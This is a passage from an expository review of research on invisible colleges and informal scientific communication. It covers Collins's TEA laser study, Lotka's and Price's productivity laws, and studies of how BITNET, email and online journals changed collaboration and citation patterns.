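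The critics also disagreed about what to call these groups. Chubin lists 15 terms that sociologists had used, including "social circle", "problem domain", "cognitive region", "theory group" and "school of thought". Some belonged to a particular theory or technique, and others named a stage in a group's development. He thought perhaps only "invisible college" had come into wide use, and that the terms' meanings changed with the user's discipline and mood. Two sociologists could therefore appear to disagree about research communities when they had studied different things.

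However, an arbitrary threshold can still yield a reliable result. If the same sleep researchers remain at the centre whether the threshold is two, three or four contacts, their position does not depend on which of these is chosen. Investigators can also compare lists made in different ways, as Collins did when he looked for British laboratories that were building a new kind of laser. He asked each laboratory for the names of others and ended up with seven. He then found three of the seven through a questionnaire sent to every physics department in the country, four through grant applications and one through a search for papers citing the original articles. None of these methods found a laboratory that he had missed.

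The objection weakens figures such as Crawford's 73%, which depend on where the boundary lies, more than it weakens claims about who is at the centre. A boundary based on papers can also leave out a lot. The citation search would have missed six of the seven laboratories Collins found, probably in part because some had not yet published anything.

### What questionnaires and citations miss

Collins based his main objection on tacit knowledge, which people cannot put into words. He argued that all knowledge, even in mathematics, depends partly on it. A pupil may remember which week a teacher taught him to solve equations. But he could not name the week he learned how symbols work, for example that *x* means the same in chalk as in print, because he picked that up without noticing.

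Collins thought that researchers learn what they may do with a concept in much the same way as they learn what they may do with a piece of apparatus, and that this learning makes someone a competent member of a group. Questionnaires and citations record only the influences that people can name, so they may miss the contacts through which a newcomer learns to work as the others do.

Collins illustrated the argument with the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser, a case in which it was easy to tell whether someone had learned the skill. The laser produces its beam from carbon dioxide at about normal air pressure, where an electrical discharge tends to collapse into a spark instead of spreading evenly through the gas. The TEA design prevents this with pulses too short for a spark to form, sent across the laser instead of along it. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin,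 had one running in early 1968 but could not announce it until 1970 because the work was secret.

Collins began interviewing members of the seven British laboratories in the summer of 1971, and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. The laser equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

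Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build the laser from written sources alone, even with drafts and internal reports, though several had tried. Most of the British scientists had first heard of it from a short item in *New Scientist*. The first journal article followed in June 1970, after another journal had rejected an earlier paper as not particularly interesting. A member of Origin told Collins that articles always showed that their authors had done the work, but never gave enough detail for anyone else to do it.

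The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff transfers. Even then, many first attempts failed, because the people who had built a working laser did not know which features mattered. A scientist at Origin realized only from past experience that another laboratory's laser worked because of a property of its transformer that everyone had thought insignificant. One British group outside the seven built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up.

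The most expensive misunderstanding was about the metal electrodes. One laboratory received equations for their shape, along with the impression that they had to be cut very precisely, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory had succeeded with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that collaboration could have saved about six months and £2,000.

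The British laboratories rarely helped one another. Most of the useful information within Britain came from a single government laboratory, which Collins calls Grimbledon. In eight of the 15 possible pairs among the other six, the laboratories had not heard of each other's work on the laser. Collins told them about each other during his interviews, but no new contacts followed.

He attributed this mainly to competition. Small laboratories feared that larger ones would take their ideas and move faster. No one reported visitors being turned away outright, but some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully without volunteering anything the visitors hadn't known to ask. Grimbledon was far enough ahead that it could help others with little risk to itself.

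These results support Price's account in that informal contact was essential, since nobody could learn to build the laser from the journals. But they also weaken it, because researchers working on the same problem did not necessarily share what they knew, and a visitor might have learned nothing from a visit that a survey would have counted as a tie.

The study also affects how we should read the indirect ties that Crane and Crawford traced. Two of Collins's respondents described failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser. Unlike news, which almost anyone can pass on, this skill passed only through people who had it. Crawford's finding that information could reach most of her network in two steps may therefore hold only for news.

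#### Weak ties

Crane expected her respondents to forget some of their contacts, but thought they would probably remember the most important ones. Collins questioned this using an argument by the sociologist Mark Granovetter. If a researcher in one group has a close colleague in another, each is likely to introduce the other to friends, and the two groups will soon have several links. A single link between two groups is therefore probably weak, such as an occasional conversation at a conference.

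An idea that is new to a research area has to come from somewhere the area has had little contact with, so it may well arrive through a weak tie. Weak ties are the contacts that respondents are least likely to list on a questionnaire. Collins concluded that questionnaires may therefore miss some of the most important influences.

The laboratories Collins studied complicate the argument. Four of the 12 successful transfers of information he recorded involved someone moving to another laboratory for a long period, and others took repeated visits. This suggests that weak ties may be enough to bring in a new idea, but that learning a difficult skill usually takes closer contact. Crane had asked about ties between students and teachers, which Collins acknowledged are among the most likely to pass on skills, but he complained that she never showed what network each kind of tie produced on its own.

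Collins also conceded that the laser was an unusually favourable example. It was new, so nobody had learned to build it as a student, and the skill was visible in the apparatus. Theorists in other studies reported getting little from informal sources. Collins replied that people may not know where they learned something, which is true but makes his claim hard to test in a field such as finite-group theory. His study shows that surveys can miss a great deal, but not how much they missed in Crane's two areas.

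### A shared theory or a shared mailing list

Researchers in two areas could answer Crane's questionnaire identically even if one group all accepted the same theory and the other had merely received the same drafts. The answers therefore cannot show that a group shares a way of thinking, let alone that contact produced it.

Crane suggested that agreement on a paradigm may begin among a few scientists who then pass it on to many others. To test that, an investigator would have to read the papers and find out who changed their mind and when. Chubin found that only about a dozen of the 181 sources in Crane's bibliography dealt with how social life shapes the content of knowledge.

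Agreement and contact can also occur separately. Quality Research International's account of Mullins's work describes his "paradigm group" as two or more established scientists who have come to see a problem in the same new way but may never have been in touch. The NIH's exchange groups came closer to contact without agreement, since any qualified researcher could join, whatever theory they favoured.

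Price could have answered that he never claimed to study ideas. He said in the lectures that became *Little Science, Big Science* that his goal was not to discuss the content of science. Members of an invisible college in his sense don't have to agree, and rivals have good reason to read each other's drafts. The objection therefore doesn't count against the existence of these groups, but it is a serious problem for anyone who claims that they steer a research area.

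Quality Research International adds that studies of invisible colleges look only at ideas that crossed from one area to another. These studies omit ideas that could have crossed but did not, so they cannot show how much difference contact made. Collins avoided this problem by including failed attempts to build the laser as well as successful ones.

### How the groups arise

Price and Crane treated informal groups as a cause of rapid growth, but said little about why a group forms in one area and not in another. Without an independent explanation, researchers may assume that a fast-growing area must contain an invisible college. They then cannot use the area's growth as evidence of what invisible colleges do. Quality Research International calls the reasoning circular.

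According to Price, scientists wanted invisible colleges because they had too much to read. But by the 1960s this was true of scientists in nearly every area, so it cannot explain why some areas developed stronger groups than others.

Of the 12 transfers of information in Collins's study, six followed earlier exchanges on other subjects, and five depended on direct or indirect acquaintance. One of these began because a scientist had been best man at the wedding of someone in another department of the laboratory he wanted to learn from. Only one of the 12 began with a letter to strangers. New groups may therefore form mostly through existing connections. If so, an area whose founders already know people in several laboratories starts with an advantage.

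Belver Griffith and Nicholas Mullins gave a fuller answer in *Coherent Social Groups in Scientific Change* (1972), a study of small, close-knit groups that had brought about major changes in their disciplines. Unlike Crane's social circle, a coherent group has recognized leaders and a programme, meaning an agreed view of what work its members should do and how.

In related work, Mullins described four stages in the growth of such a group:

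1. In the normal stage, scientists work on related problems with little organization and train few students in them.
2. In the network stage, pairs and threes begin to talk regularly, usually after a promising result. This is the stage closest to an invisible college.
3. In the cluster stage, students and colleagues gather around the leading figures at one or a few institutions, and outsiders may begin to call the group by a name.
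4. In the specialty stage, the students take posts elsewhere, training becomes routine, and the group loses much of its community spirit.

Mullins thought that a group needs a programme, an organizer, money and a place to train students to get through these stages, and that most groups failed. This makes his account easier to test than Crane's, because an investigator can look for groups that lacked one of these and see whether they stalled. But he based the model on a single case, the phage group (biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria), and backed it with only a few other examples. He also did not explain why only some groups get money and posts. Sociologists still had no general answer in 2005, when *A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements* described them as slow to explain how new disciplines, subfields and theory groups arise.

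The circularity is easier to fix than the missing account of origins. Crane predicted that literatures grow linearly where researchers have little personal contact. This can be tested, but investigators have to measure the contact without knowing how fast the area grew. A fast-growing literature whose authors barely knew one another would then count against the prediction, as would a well-connected area that never grew quickly.

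### Structure and process

Leah Lievrouw brought several of these complaints together in *Reconciling Structure and Process in the Study of Scholarly Communication* (1990). Price and Crane had described people exchanging work informally, but later researchers mostly studied patterns in published documents, such as who cites whom. Since authors can cite one another without being in touch, Lievrouw proposed defining an invisible college by informal communication among researchers with a common interest or goal.

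Some later studies keep this distinction. *The intellectual structure and substance of the knowledge utilization field*, which maps research on how people put knowledge to use, analyses which authors other papers cite together. It calls the key authors a "core set", Collins's term for the few scientists who produce and certify knowledge on a question. Members of a core set need not be in frequent contact, so the study keeps the term separate from "invisible college". *Collaboration patterns in the German political science co-authorship network* instead uses Crane's concepts to search joint publications for influential people and the clusters around them. Its data include books and chapters, which makes the record of co-authorship fuller than journal articles alone would, but they don't cover people who talked without publishing together.

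Alesia Zuccala tried to repair the concept in *Modeling the Invisible College* (2006). She accepted Lievrouw's distinction but argued that an invisible college has both a structure and a process, so a study needs evidence of each. Her model has three parts. The subject specialty is the problems and publications that the members share. The scientists are social actors who may cooperate, compete or avoid one another. The information use environment is the setting in which they find, exchange and use information, including their institutes, meetings and work habits.

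The model is an improvement because evidence about one part can correct a mistaken impression from another. For example, a citation map of the subject might place two authors side by side, while interviews show that they have never spoken. But the model is mainly a guide to what to study. It does not explain why invisible colleges form, and an investigator still has to decide how much informal contact is enough for a group to count as one.

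### A working checklist

Five conditions survive these objections, provided that an investigator has the right evidence for each.

| Condition | Evidence needed | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered members | Where each person worked at the time of the exchange | A list of authors without their workplaces |
| Informal exchange ahead of publication | Dated drafts, letters, messages or visits that came before the papers that used them | Citations of published papers |
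| A core that links the rest | A map of contacts that breaks up without a few people, and examples of news or skills that passed through them | High output or many citations |
| No formal membership | People joining and leaving without anyone admitting or removing them | The lack of a surviving membership list |
| Joint problem selection | Records of members taking up, dividing or dropping problems after discussing them | Several papers on the same topic |

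Joint problem selection is the hardest condition to check, because it requires reading what the members wrote to one another. It also addresses the complaint about content, because it excludes a group that only shares a mailing list. The list of conditions leaves out power, rapid growth and agreement on a theory, so that a researcher can ask whether invisible colleges have these features without assuming the answer. If a condition involves a threshold, such as the size of the core, the researcher should choose the threshold before looking at the results and then check whether a different threshold would change them.

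The Helmholtz Club, a group of about 20 vision and brain researchers in Southern California with Francis Crick as its patron, met some of these conditions but not all. *Of the Helmholtz Club, South-Californian seedbed for visual and cognitive neuroscience* quotes one scientist who believed that many of the key ideas about vision came out of its unpublished meetings. Another had someone else teach his class so that he would never miss a meeting. These accounts are good evidence of informal exchange, though they rest on the participants' memories. But the members lived close enough to meet regularly in person, so the club was not scattered in Price's sense.

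The British laser builders were not an invisible college, although they worked in different cities, exchanged know-how that was not in the journals and had no formal membership. A map of their contacts would seem to show a core, because so many of the links ran to Grimbledon. But Grimbledon was a common supplier of expertise that did little to link the builders to one another, and they guarded their plans instead of choosing problems together.

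## How few authors produce most of the papers

In almost every research area, a few authors write many papers and most write only one or two. Crane's rural sociologists and the biochemists in the first exchange group both followed this pattern. It also appears in fields where nobody has looked for an invisible college, so having a few prolific authors may be normal whether or not they form a group.

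### Lotka's law

In 1926, the American statistician Alfred Lotka found that the number of authors with *n* papers falls roughly as 1/*n*². For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and 6 with four.

To turn these ratios into shares of all authors, we add them up:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.645.

The share of authors with exactly one paper is then 1/1.645, or about 61%. The share with two is a quarter of that, about 15%, and the share with three is a ninth, about 7%.

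Lotka's main source was the index of *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907 to 1916, where he counted the entries for 6,891 chemists whose names began with A or B. He also counted 1,325 physicists in Felix Auerbach's tables of the history of physics up to 1900, which covered only outstanding contributions. Coile (1978) reports in *Lotka's Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* that 57.9% of the chemists and 59.2% of the physicists had a single entry, close to the predicted 61%.

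These data have important limits. Lotka gave all the credit for a joint paper to its senior author. He also fitted his line only to chemists with up to 30 papers and physicists with up to 17, because too few people had published more than that to give steady numbers. Bensman and Smolinsky (2016), in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, calculate that this left out about 17% of the chemistry papers and 13% of the physics contributions. The most prolific chemist, the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden, had 346 papers.

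Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, reanalyzed the full chemistry data and found a best-fitting exponent of 1.97, almost exactly Lotka's 2. But a second formula, in which very high output is rarer than the simple law predicts, fitted significantly better. A rough check supports this. The inverse-square law predicts about 137 chemists with more than 30 papers. The chemists who actually had more than 30 wrote 3,818 papers in total, and at 31 or more each, there were at most 123 of them.

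Later researchers let the exponent vary from field to field. With a higher exponent, a larger share of authors have only one paper and fewer are prolific. Nicholls (1987), in *The Lotka Hypothesis And Bibliometric Methodology*, reanalysed earlier studies with a consistent method and found that this version fitted surprisingly well. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) gives an exponent of 2.84 for publications on artificial intelligence, which implies that about 81% of authors have a single paper.

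Some of the reported successes are doubtful. *Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity* (2021) covers 23,767 authors in brain concussion research and reports a good fit with an exponent of 1.97. With that exponent, the formula predicts that 60% of authors would have only one paper, but 70% did. By Coile's standard, the gap is about ten times larger than chance could explain. Coile also overturned two earlier claims of success. One was a study of a journal on the history of technology, in which 125 of the 164 senior authors (76%) had written only one article.

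The general pattern of many occasional authors and a few prolific ones is therefore well established, but the exact proportions are not.

### Price's square-root law

Under Price's square-root law, half of a field's papers come from the square root of its number of authors. His former students also use "Price's law" for the separate claim that science grows exponentially.

Social scientists already had a similar rule about the size of elites, which they attributed to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. The linguist George Zipf remarked in 1949 that nobody seemed able to say where Rousseau had written it, according to *Rousseau's law*, a query about the rule's origins.

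Price thought his law followed from Lotka's. Whether it does depends on how many papers the most productive author has. Suppose a field has 10,000 authors and follows the inverse-square law exactly. About 6,079 of them have one paper, and 6,079/*n*² have *n* papers. Those with *n* papers write *n* × 6,079/*n*² = 6,079/*n* papers in all, so the field's total is

6,079 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …).

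This sum does not converge, so the total number of papers depends on the maximum we set for any one author. The table shows the result for four such maximums.

| Most papers by one author | Total papers | Share written by the top 100 | Authors needed for half the papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 56,400 | 50% | about 100 |
| 1,000 | 45,500 | 38% | about 250 |
| 100 | 31,500 | 19% | about 750 |
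| 30 | 24,300 | 10% | about 1,280 |

The square-root law holds in the first row, where the most productive author has 6,000 papers and Lotka's formula predicts only one author with that many. That person would have to publish a paper every three days for 45 years. With a more believable maximum of 100 papers, about 750 people produce half the output, instead of 100.

Price (1976), in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, derived the square-root law from an extreme case in which the top author has about as many papers as the field has authors. But he wrote that the numbers of very productive authors in Lotka's data and elsewhere fall more steeply than the inverse-square law implies, closer to 1/*n*³. He gave two versions of his formula that were better suited to authors. In a field of 10,000 authors, the top 100 would write about 14% of the papers under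 one version and 19% under the other.

Lotka's own data on chemists also contradict the square-root law. With 6,891 chemists, the top 83 (the square root) should have written half of the 22,934 papers. The chemists with more than 30 papers each wrote 3,818 in total. Even if we credit all of these to the top 83 and add 30 more for each of them, the total is 6,308, or 28%. The same generous calculation gives the top 36 physicists only 31%.

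Direct tests have not supported Price's square root law either. In *Price distribution. An exact formulation of Price's "square root law"*, Glänzel and Schubert (1985) worked out a distribution of papers that would satisfy the law exactly, but found no empirical support for it as a model of how much authors publish. Nicholls (1988) found that Lotka's law described the data better.

The law also gives inconsistent answers when the boundaries of a field change, as *Price's law is not intensive* (2021) points out. Suppose two unrelated fields have 10,000 authors each and publish the same number of papers, and that 100 people write half the papers in each, as the law predicts. Together the fields have 20,000 authors, and 200 of them write half the papers, but the law predicts 141, the square root of 20,000.

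The square-root law is therefore unreliable. This removes one of Price's reasons for thinking that an invisible college has about a hundred members, but not his argument based on the effort of keeping in touch.

#### A mistake about growth

People still sometimes use Price's law to predict how fast a field will progress. A 2022 forum post on the number of AI safety researchers said that, under the law, productivity increases linearly while the number of contributors increases exponentially. A commenter pointed out that this was wrong because the square root of an exponential is still exponential.

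Suppose the number of authors grows by 21% a year. The productive core grows as the square root of that number, and the square root of 1.21 is 1.1, so the core grows by 10% a year. It doubles in about 7.3 years, compared with 3.6 years for the whole field. A core of 20 people would reach about 135 after 20 years, compared with 60 if it grew linearly by two people a year.

Another problem with using the law this way is that it describes how a field's papers are distributed among its authors, not how many papers they write in total. If the mix of occasional and prolific authors stays the same, twice as many authors will write twice as many papers.

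The post now makes this argument with Lotka's law, using an exponent of 2.3 fitted to six months of posts on the Alignment Forum. An exponent from such a short period is hard to compare with Lotka's, because someone who posts once every six months looks like a one-time author. Price found a similar effect in citations to papers, where his exponent fell from 5.3 for a quarter of a year to 3.2 for a full year and 2.1 for five years.

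### Success breeds success

In his 1976 article, Price also attributed uneven output to what he called cumulative advantage. An author who has published many papers is more likely to publish again than one who has published few, so small early differences grow.

He illustrated this with an urn of coloured balls. In the version that best fits authors, each author starts with one published paper and an urn containing one red ball and two black ones. An author who draws a red ball publishes again and puts the ball back with an extra red one, while an author who draws a black ball leaves the field.

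Imagine 600 authors who each start with such an urn:

1. On the first draw, the chance of red is one in three. About 200 authors publish a second paper, and 400 leave with one.
2. Those who remain have two red balls and two black ones. About 100 publish a third paper, and 100 leave with two.
3. The rest have three red balls and two black ones. About 60 publish a fourth paper, and 40 leave with three.

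The shares of authors with one, two and three papers are therefore 67%, 17% and 7%, close to Lotka's 61%, 15% and 7%. All 600 authors began with the same chance of success, and luck alone made some of them prolific.

Earlier models of this kind also made success less likely after a failure, by adding a black ball whenever someone drew one. Price thought this was wrong for publication, because failing to publish a paper is not an event that anyone notices. In his model, success improves the odds of further success without failure reducing them.

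As a check, Price used a slightly different version of his formula to calculate the output of the most prolific author in a population of a million, and got 3,400 papers. The highest real total he knew of was 3,904, attributed to T. D. A. Cockerell, an entomologist at the University of Colorado. Lotka's inverse-square law predicts about 600,000. The comparison is strong evidence against extending Lotka's law to the most prolific authors, but a single record holder is little evidence of why some authors publish more than others.

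Price suspected that citations kept the process going, because an author whose first papers are cited gains confidence and a better chance of promotion, and so has more reason to write another. In work with Suha Gürsey, he had found that transient authors had about a one in four chance of seeing their only paper cited. The figure was about 70% for continuing authors outside the core, and almost all continuing core authors received citations every year. These figures fit his explanation, but they would also fit a simpler one, in which better researchers write papers that are more worth citing and are more likely to stay in science.

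### Other ways to get the same curve

Suppose luck and past success make no difference, and each author publishes at their own constant rate. Some authors have higher rates because they write faster, have more talent or better equipment, or teach less. If these rates vary enough, a few authors will still write a large share of the papers. *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) describes a model of this kind, which leads to a negative binomial distribution and fits real publication counts well.

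Price's article shows why a good fit cannot establish which explanation is right. The older urn model, in which failure also makes further failure more likely, leads to a negative binomial too. The distribution of papers can therefore be the same whether early luck decides everything or authors differ from the start. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would have to follow authors over time and find out whether an early success changed how much similar people went on to publish.

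Authors also differ in how long they keep publishing. If 100 authors each write one paper a year, and 90 leave after one year while the other ten stay for nine, the ten will write 90 of the 180 papers. A tenth of all authors then produce half the papers without working any faster than the rest. Price and Gürsey found that authors differed less in how quickly they published than in how long they went on publishing, and that perhaps two-thirds of all authors were transient.

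This finding doesn't rule out cumulative advantage, because in Price's model success keeps people publishing. But people also leave for reasons unrelated to success, such as finishing a doctorate and taking a job in industry, and the number of papers they wrote doesn't show why they left.

The remaining explanation is how investigators credit papers to authors. Suppose the head of a laboratory writes ten papers, each with a different student. If every author gets full credit, the head has ten papers and each student has one. If the authors share the credit equally, the head has five papers and each student has half a paper. If only the senior author gets credit, as in Lotka's data, the head has ten papers and the students don't appear in the count unless they have written something else.

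Lotka noted that the highest totals on his list were not the work of one person, because he credited joint papers to the senior author. This choice matters more as teams grow. Hildrun Kretschmer and Ronald Rousseau argued in 2001 that "author inflation", the rising number of names on papers, makes Lotka's law break down. Price admitted in 1976 that nobody had an adequate theory of how to divide the credit for a joint paper.

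Lotka found a regularity in how many papers people write, but he did not claim to know what produced it. He warned that the form of such a distribution "throws little or no light on the underlying physical relations".

### Prolific authors who never meet

None of these explanations requires the productive authors to know one another. In Price's model, each author draws from a separate urn and no draw affects anyone else's chances, yet a few authors still end up with most of the papers. This also happens if people differ only in talent or in how long they stay.

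Contact may still make authors more productive, and in some areas it probably does. But an investigator who ranks authors by output and calls the top of the list an invisible college has only assumed that those authors are in contact. Crane had to ask the rural sociologists about their contacts to show that the most prolific of them connected the rest.

Among Lotka's 6,891 chemists, two people with 50 papers each could have spent the whole decade on different compounds without ever exchanging a letter.

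## Whether email, preprints and forums opened these groups

The laser builders Collins studied could not learn to build the laser from journals, so it mattered a great deal whom they knew. Computer networks have since made it easy to contact strangers and to share work with everyone at once. Insiders are the researchers who already get drafts and news from the leading people in their area. If informal exchange was valuable because it was private and early, their advantage over equally able outsiders should shrink once the outsiders can use these networks.

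Evidence about any one technology tests only part of this hypothesis. Email makes contact easier, but a message still goes only to the people its sender chooses. Online journals are easier to reach than printed ones, but insiders may have had a draft for months before the paper appears. Public forums and preprint servers, where researchers post papers before journal review, can make work public early. The main quantitative studies are about email and online journals.

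"Opening" a research area can also mean four different things:

| Outcome | What an investigator would look for |
|---|---|
| Access to papers | Outsiders read work that they could not get before |
| New collaborations | Outsiders write papers with people they had not worked with |
| Productivity | Outsiders publish more papers, or better ones |
| Who is listened to | Other researchers cite outsiders' work and act on it |

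A lecturer at a small college might read every new draft in her area and still have nobody to work with. She might also publish twice as much as before without any of the area's leading researchers noticing.

### Free papers and their readers

Philip Davis and colleagues at Cornell University tested the effect of access with a randomized trial, in which some journal articles were free to everyone and others required a subscription. The Wilson Quarterly's *virtually invisible* reports that the free articles had many more readers but no more citations. Because the free articles were chosen at random, their extra readers cannot be explained simply by higher quality.

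A larger study by the sociologist James Evans and a graduate student found that free access did lead to more citations. It covered about 26 million articles published from 1998 to 2005 in more than 8,000 journals. Dolgin reports in *Online access = more citations* that the effect was strongest in the developing world and in biomedicine. The two results may be compatible. Researchers at rich universities can usually read an article through their library, so free access changes little for them, but it gives researchers whose libraries cannot afford the journal another paper to cite. Evans's study is weaker evidence about cause than Davis's, however, because it was not a randomized trial.

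### Email and new collaborations

Some of the earliest evidence on email comes from *The Virtual College* (1996), for which Walsh and Bayma interviewed academic scientists in mathematics, physics, chemistry and experimental biology. They found signs of new patterns of collaboration, more communication within existing collaborations, and effects on scientists at the periphery. These changes depended heavily on what access the scientists had and on how their field already worked. Mathematicians generally met in person first, at a conference or during a visit, and carried on by network once they knew they could work together. Chemists used networks much less, possibly in part because networks spread information. The laser builders had guarded their plans for a similar reason.

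In *Restructuring Research* (2006), Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb measured how BITNET, an early academic network that carried email, mailing lists and files, affected collaboration between universities. The network's first two members, in May 1981, were the City University of New York and Yale, Price's university. Agrawal and Goldfarb collected 16,495 papers published from 1981 to 1991 in seven electrical engineering journals and looked at which of 270 American universities had published together.

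The universities joined BITNET in different years, so Agrawal and Goldfarb could compare changes in collaboration across all 36,315 possible pairs. Suppose universities A and B had both joined by 1984, and C joined in 1988. If joint papers between A and B became more common after 1984, while those between A and C did not, the network is a likely reason.

Collaboration rose by about 40% once both universities had joined BITNET, after adjusting for changes in the departments, such as research spending and doctorates awarded. It did not rise significantly before they joined, or when only one of them had. Both results count against the explanation that growing departments simply happened to join as they began to collaborate more. Agrawal and Goldfarb could not rule this out entirely, and they claimed only that BITNET made collaboration easier for people who already wanted it.

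The gains were uneven and mostly brought in universities that were already fairly close to the inner circle. Agrawal and Goldfarb divided the universities into three groups of 90 by how much National Science Foundation funding they had received. Collaboration between the top and middle groups rose by 133%, and it also rose within the middle group. Pairs that included a university from the bottom group showed no significant change.

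They were often close geographically too. The largest gains were between top and middle universities near each other, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University in the Boston area. This fits the idea that people first get to know each other face to face and then use email to keep a project going. If email were a substitute for travel, distant researchers would be expected to gain the most, because they save the most travel. In a sample of 163 collaborations, a significant fraction involved people who had been at the same institution, usually as professor and student. Email therefore seems to have strengthened the kind of tie that Crane had asked about in her questionnaire.

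Some of the collaborations were new, however. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022) found in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* that inventors with ties to universities patented substantially more after BITNET arrived, mainly through patents by new teams of inventors. Members of these teams had not invented together before, though they may have known each other.

### Who published more

Agrawal and Goldfarb could not tell whether BITNET raised output overall, because they counted papers in a fixed set of journals with limited space. *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns* (Ding, Levin and colleagues, 2009) instead followed the careers of 3,771 life scientists at 430 American institutions. It compared scientists whose campus had joined BITNET at least a year earlier with those who did not yet have it.

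Ding and colleagues found that BITNET, an early university computer network, had no significant effect on the average scientist's output. But scientists at universities ranked 26th to 50th published 17% more with it, and those at lower-ranked universities 6% more. Those in the top 25 did not gain. Women published about 13% more with it, a significantly larger effect than for men. Ding and colleagues suggest that email most helps scientists who cannot easily move or travel. Women also gained more new co-authors than men did, which fits this explanation.

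Researchers outside the top 25 universities were catching up in the number of papers they published, but only scientists at those universities moved into journals with a higher impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles), with an average increase of 11%. Average impact factor is a crude measure of quality, but it reflects whose work gets attention better than a count of papers does.

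The journal version published the following year, *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns*, used a smaller sample of 3,114 scientists at 314 institutions and found that BITNET did raise productivity on average. The average effect is uncertain because the two versions differ on it, but both found that some groups gained more than others.

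Both studies measured whether a campus had the network, not whether a particular scientist used it. The network also spread unevenly. Nearly all the top 25 institutions had BITNET within about five years, but only half of those outside the top 50 had it by the end of 1990. For several years, it was mostly insiders who had access to the technology that might have reduced their advantage.

#### The fading advantage of an elite department

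If email and cheaper travel make distant colleagues as useful as those down the corridor, working at a leading university should matter less than it used to. Kim, Morse and Zingales (2009) tested this in economics and finance in *Are elite universities losing their competitive edge?*. They traced everyone who held a post at one of 25 top universities between 1970 and 2001, more than 3,200 people.

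Members of a leading department may be productive because the department makes them so or because it hires people who already are. Kim and colleagues separated these two explanations by following economists who moved. If economists generally publish more after moving to a top department, the department probably helped.

In the 1970s, moving to a top-five university raised an economist's output by about 60%. By the 1990s, this effect had almost disappeared. Of the 25 economics departments studied, 17 significantly raised their members' output in the 1970s, but only two did in the 1990s. Having productive colleagues no longer made a measurable difference. Having the editor of a major journal in the department helped in the 1970s but had a slightly negative effect by the 1990s.

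The gap in average output between the top 25 and other universities nevertheless grew. Suppose that in the 1970s a top department added one paper a year to each member's output and hired people who would have written one more than others wherever they worked, so the gap was two papers. If the department later added nothing but hired people who would have written three more, the gap would be three. An outsider would then gain less from a post there, but the best researchers would be even more concentrated in one place.

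This is good evidence that physical closeness came to matter less, but weaker evidence that email was the reason. Kim and colleagues did not measure who had email, and telephone calls and flights were also becoming cheaper. Still, their explanation fits the rise in joint work across universities. In the early 1970s, about 32% of co-authored papers in leading journals by authors at the top 25 universities included someone from a less prestigious university. By 2004, 61% did.

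### Who gets cited

Evans (2008), in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, argued that citations became more concentrated as journals went online, even though far more people had access to far more papers. He combined a database of 34 million articles with records of when each journal's back issues came online, and compared each journal with itself over time.

The number of distinct articles cited rose every year from 1965 to 2005, but Evans estimated that it would have been higher if journals had stayed on paper. In his model, putting five more years of a typical journal online would reduce the number of its articles cited in a year from about 600 to 200. Each additional year that was free online was associated with a 14% drop in the number of articles cited. His explanation was that readers leafing through a printed volume come across unrelated papers, whereas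 those following links soon reach the papers everybody else already cites.

The replies questioned both the cause and the meaning of this result. The Scholarly Kitchen's *online journal paradox* (2008) blamed the search tools that came with online access, which rank papers by relevance or citation count. If that is right, a different ranking could have a different effect. Open Access News (2008) asked whether researchers might be reading more widely and then choosing more carefully what to cite. The question is reasonable, because Davis's trial found many more readers without more citations.

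Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, disputed that the narrowing had happened. They counted the citations received by more than 27 million papers. In medicine, the most-cited 24% of papers published in 1990 received 80% of citations within two years, compared with the most-cited 33% of papers published in 2005. The share of papers accounting for 80% of citations also rose from 23% to 28% in the natural sciences and engineering, and from 19% to 28% in the social sciences. Only the humanities showed no trend.

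They also used Evans's measure of concentration, the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of each paper's squared share of the citations. It fell too, but this is less informative because an increase in the number of papers can lower the index on its own. If ten papers share the citations equally, the index is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and if a hundred do, it is 0.01.

The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Evans estimated the effect of online access, while Larivière and colleagues measured the overall trend and did not include online access. Citations could have spread out for other reasons while online access slowed the spread. But an effect as large as the one Evans estimated should have been visible in the totals, and citations were spreading out while journals were moving online. Online access probably narrowed citation much less than his model implies.

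Citations are still very unequal. *A Century of Science* (2017) found that the top 1% of papers from a given year receive about a quarter of the citations to that year's papers. It also found that the share of citations that countries give to their own papers fell from 90% to 30% between 1900 and 2015. But much of that period came before email, and none of these studies recorded whether the newly cited authors were outsiders to their research areas.

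Anyone can post a preprint, but established researchers may benefit more than outsiders. Kim and colleagues cite the economist Glenn Ellison's finding that Harvard economists were increasingly bypassing journals because they could reach readers online without them. Less well-known researchers still had to publish in journals to build a reputation, since more people have a reason to open a preprint by someone established.

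### Why cheap contact can narrow a group

Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson gave a theoretical reason to doubt that easier contact opens groups. When people can reach more colleagues, they can choose ones whose interests are closer to their own, so groups can become narrower. For example, a researcher might have time to keep up with ten colleagues. If she can only talk to people in her building, the ten will work on a mixture of problems. If she can reach anyone in the world, she can replace them with ten people who work on exactly her problem. Her contacts will then live much further apart, but she will hear about fewer subjects.

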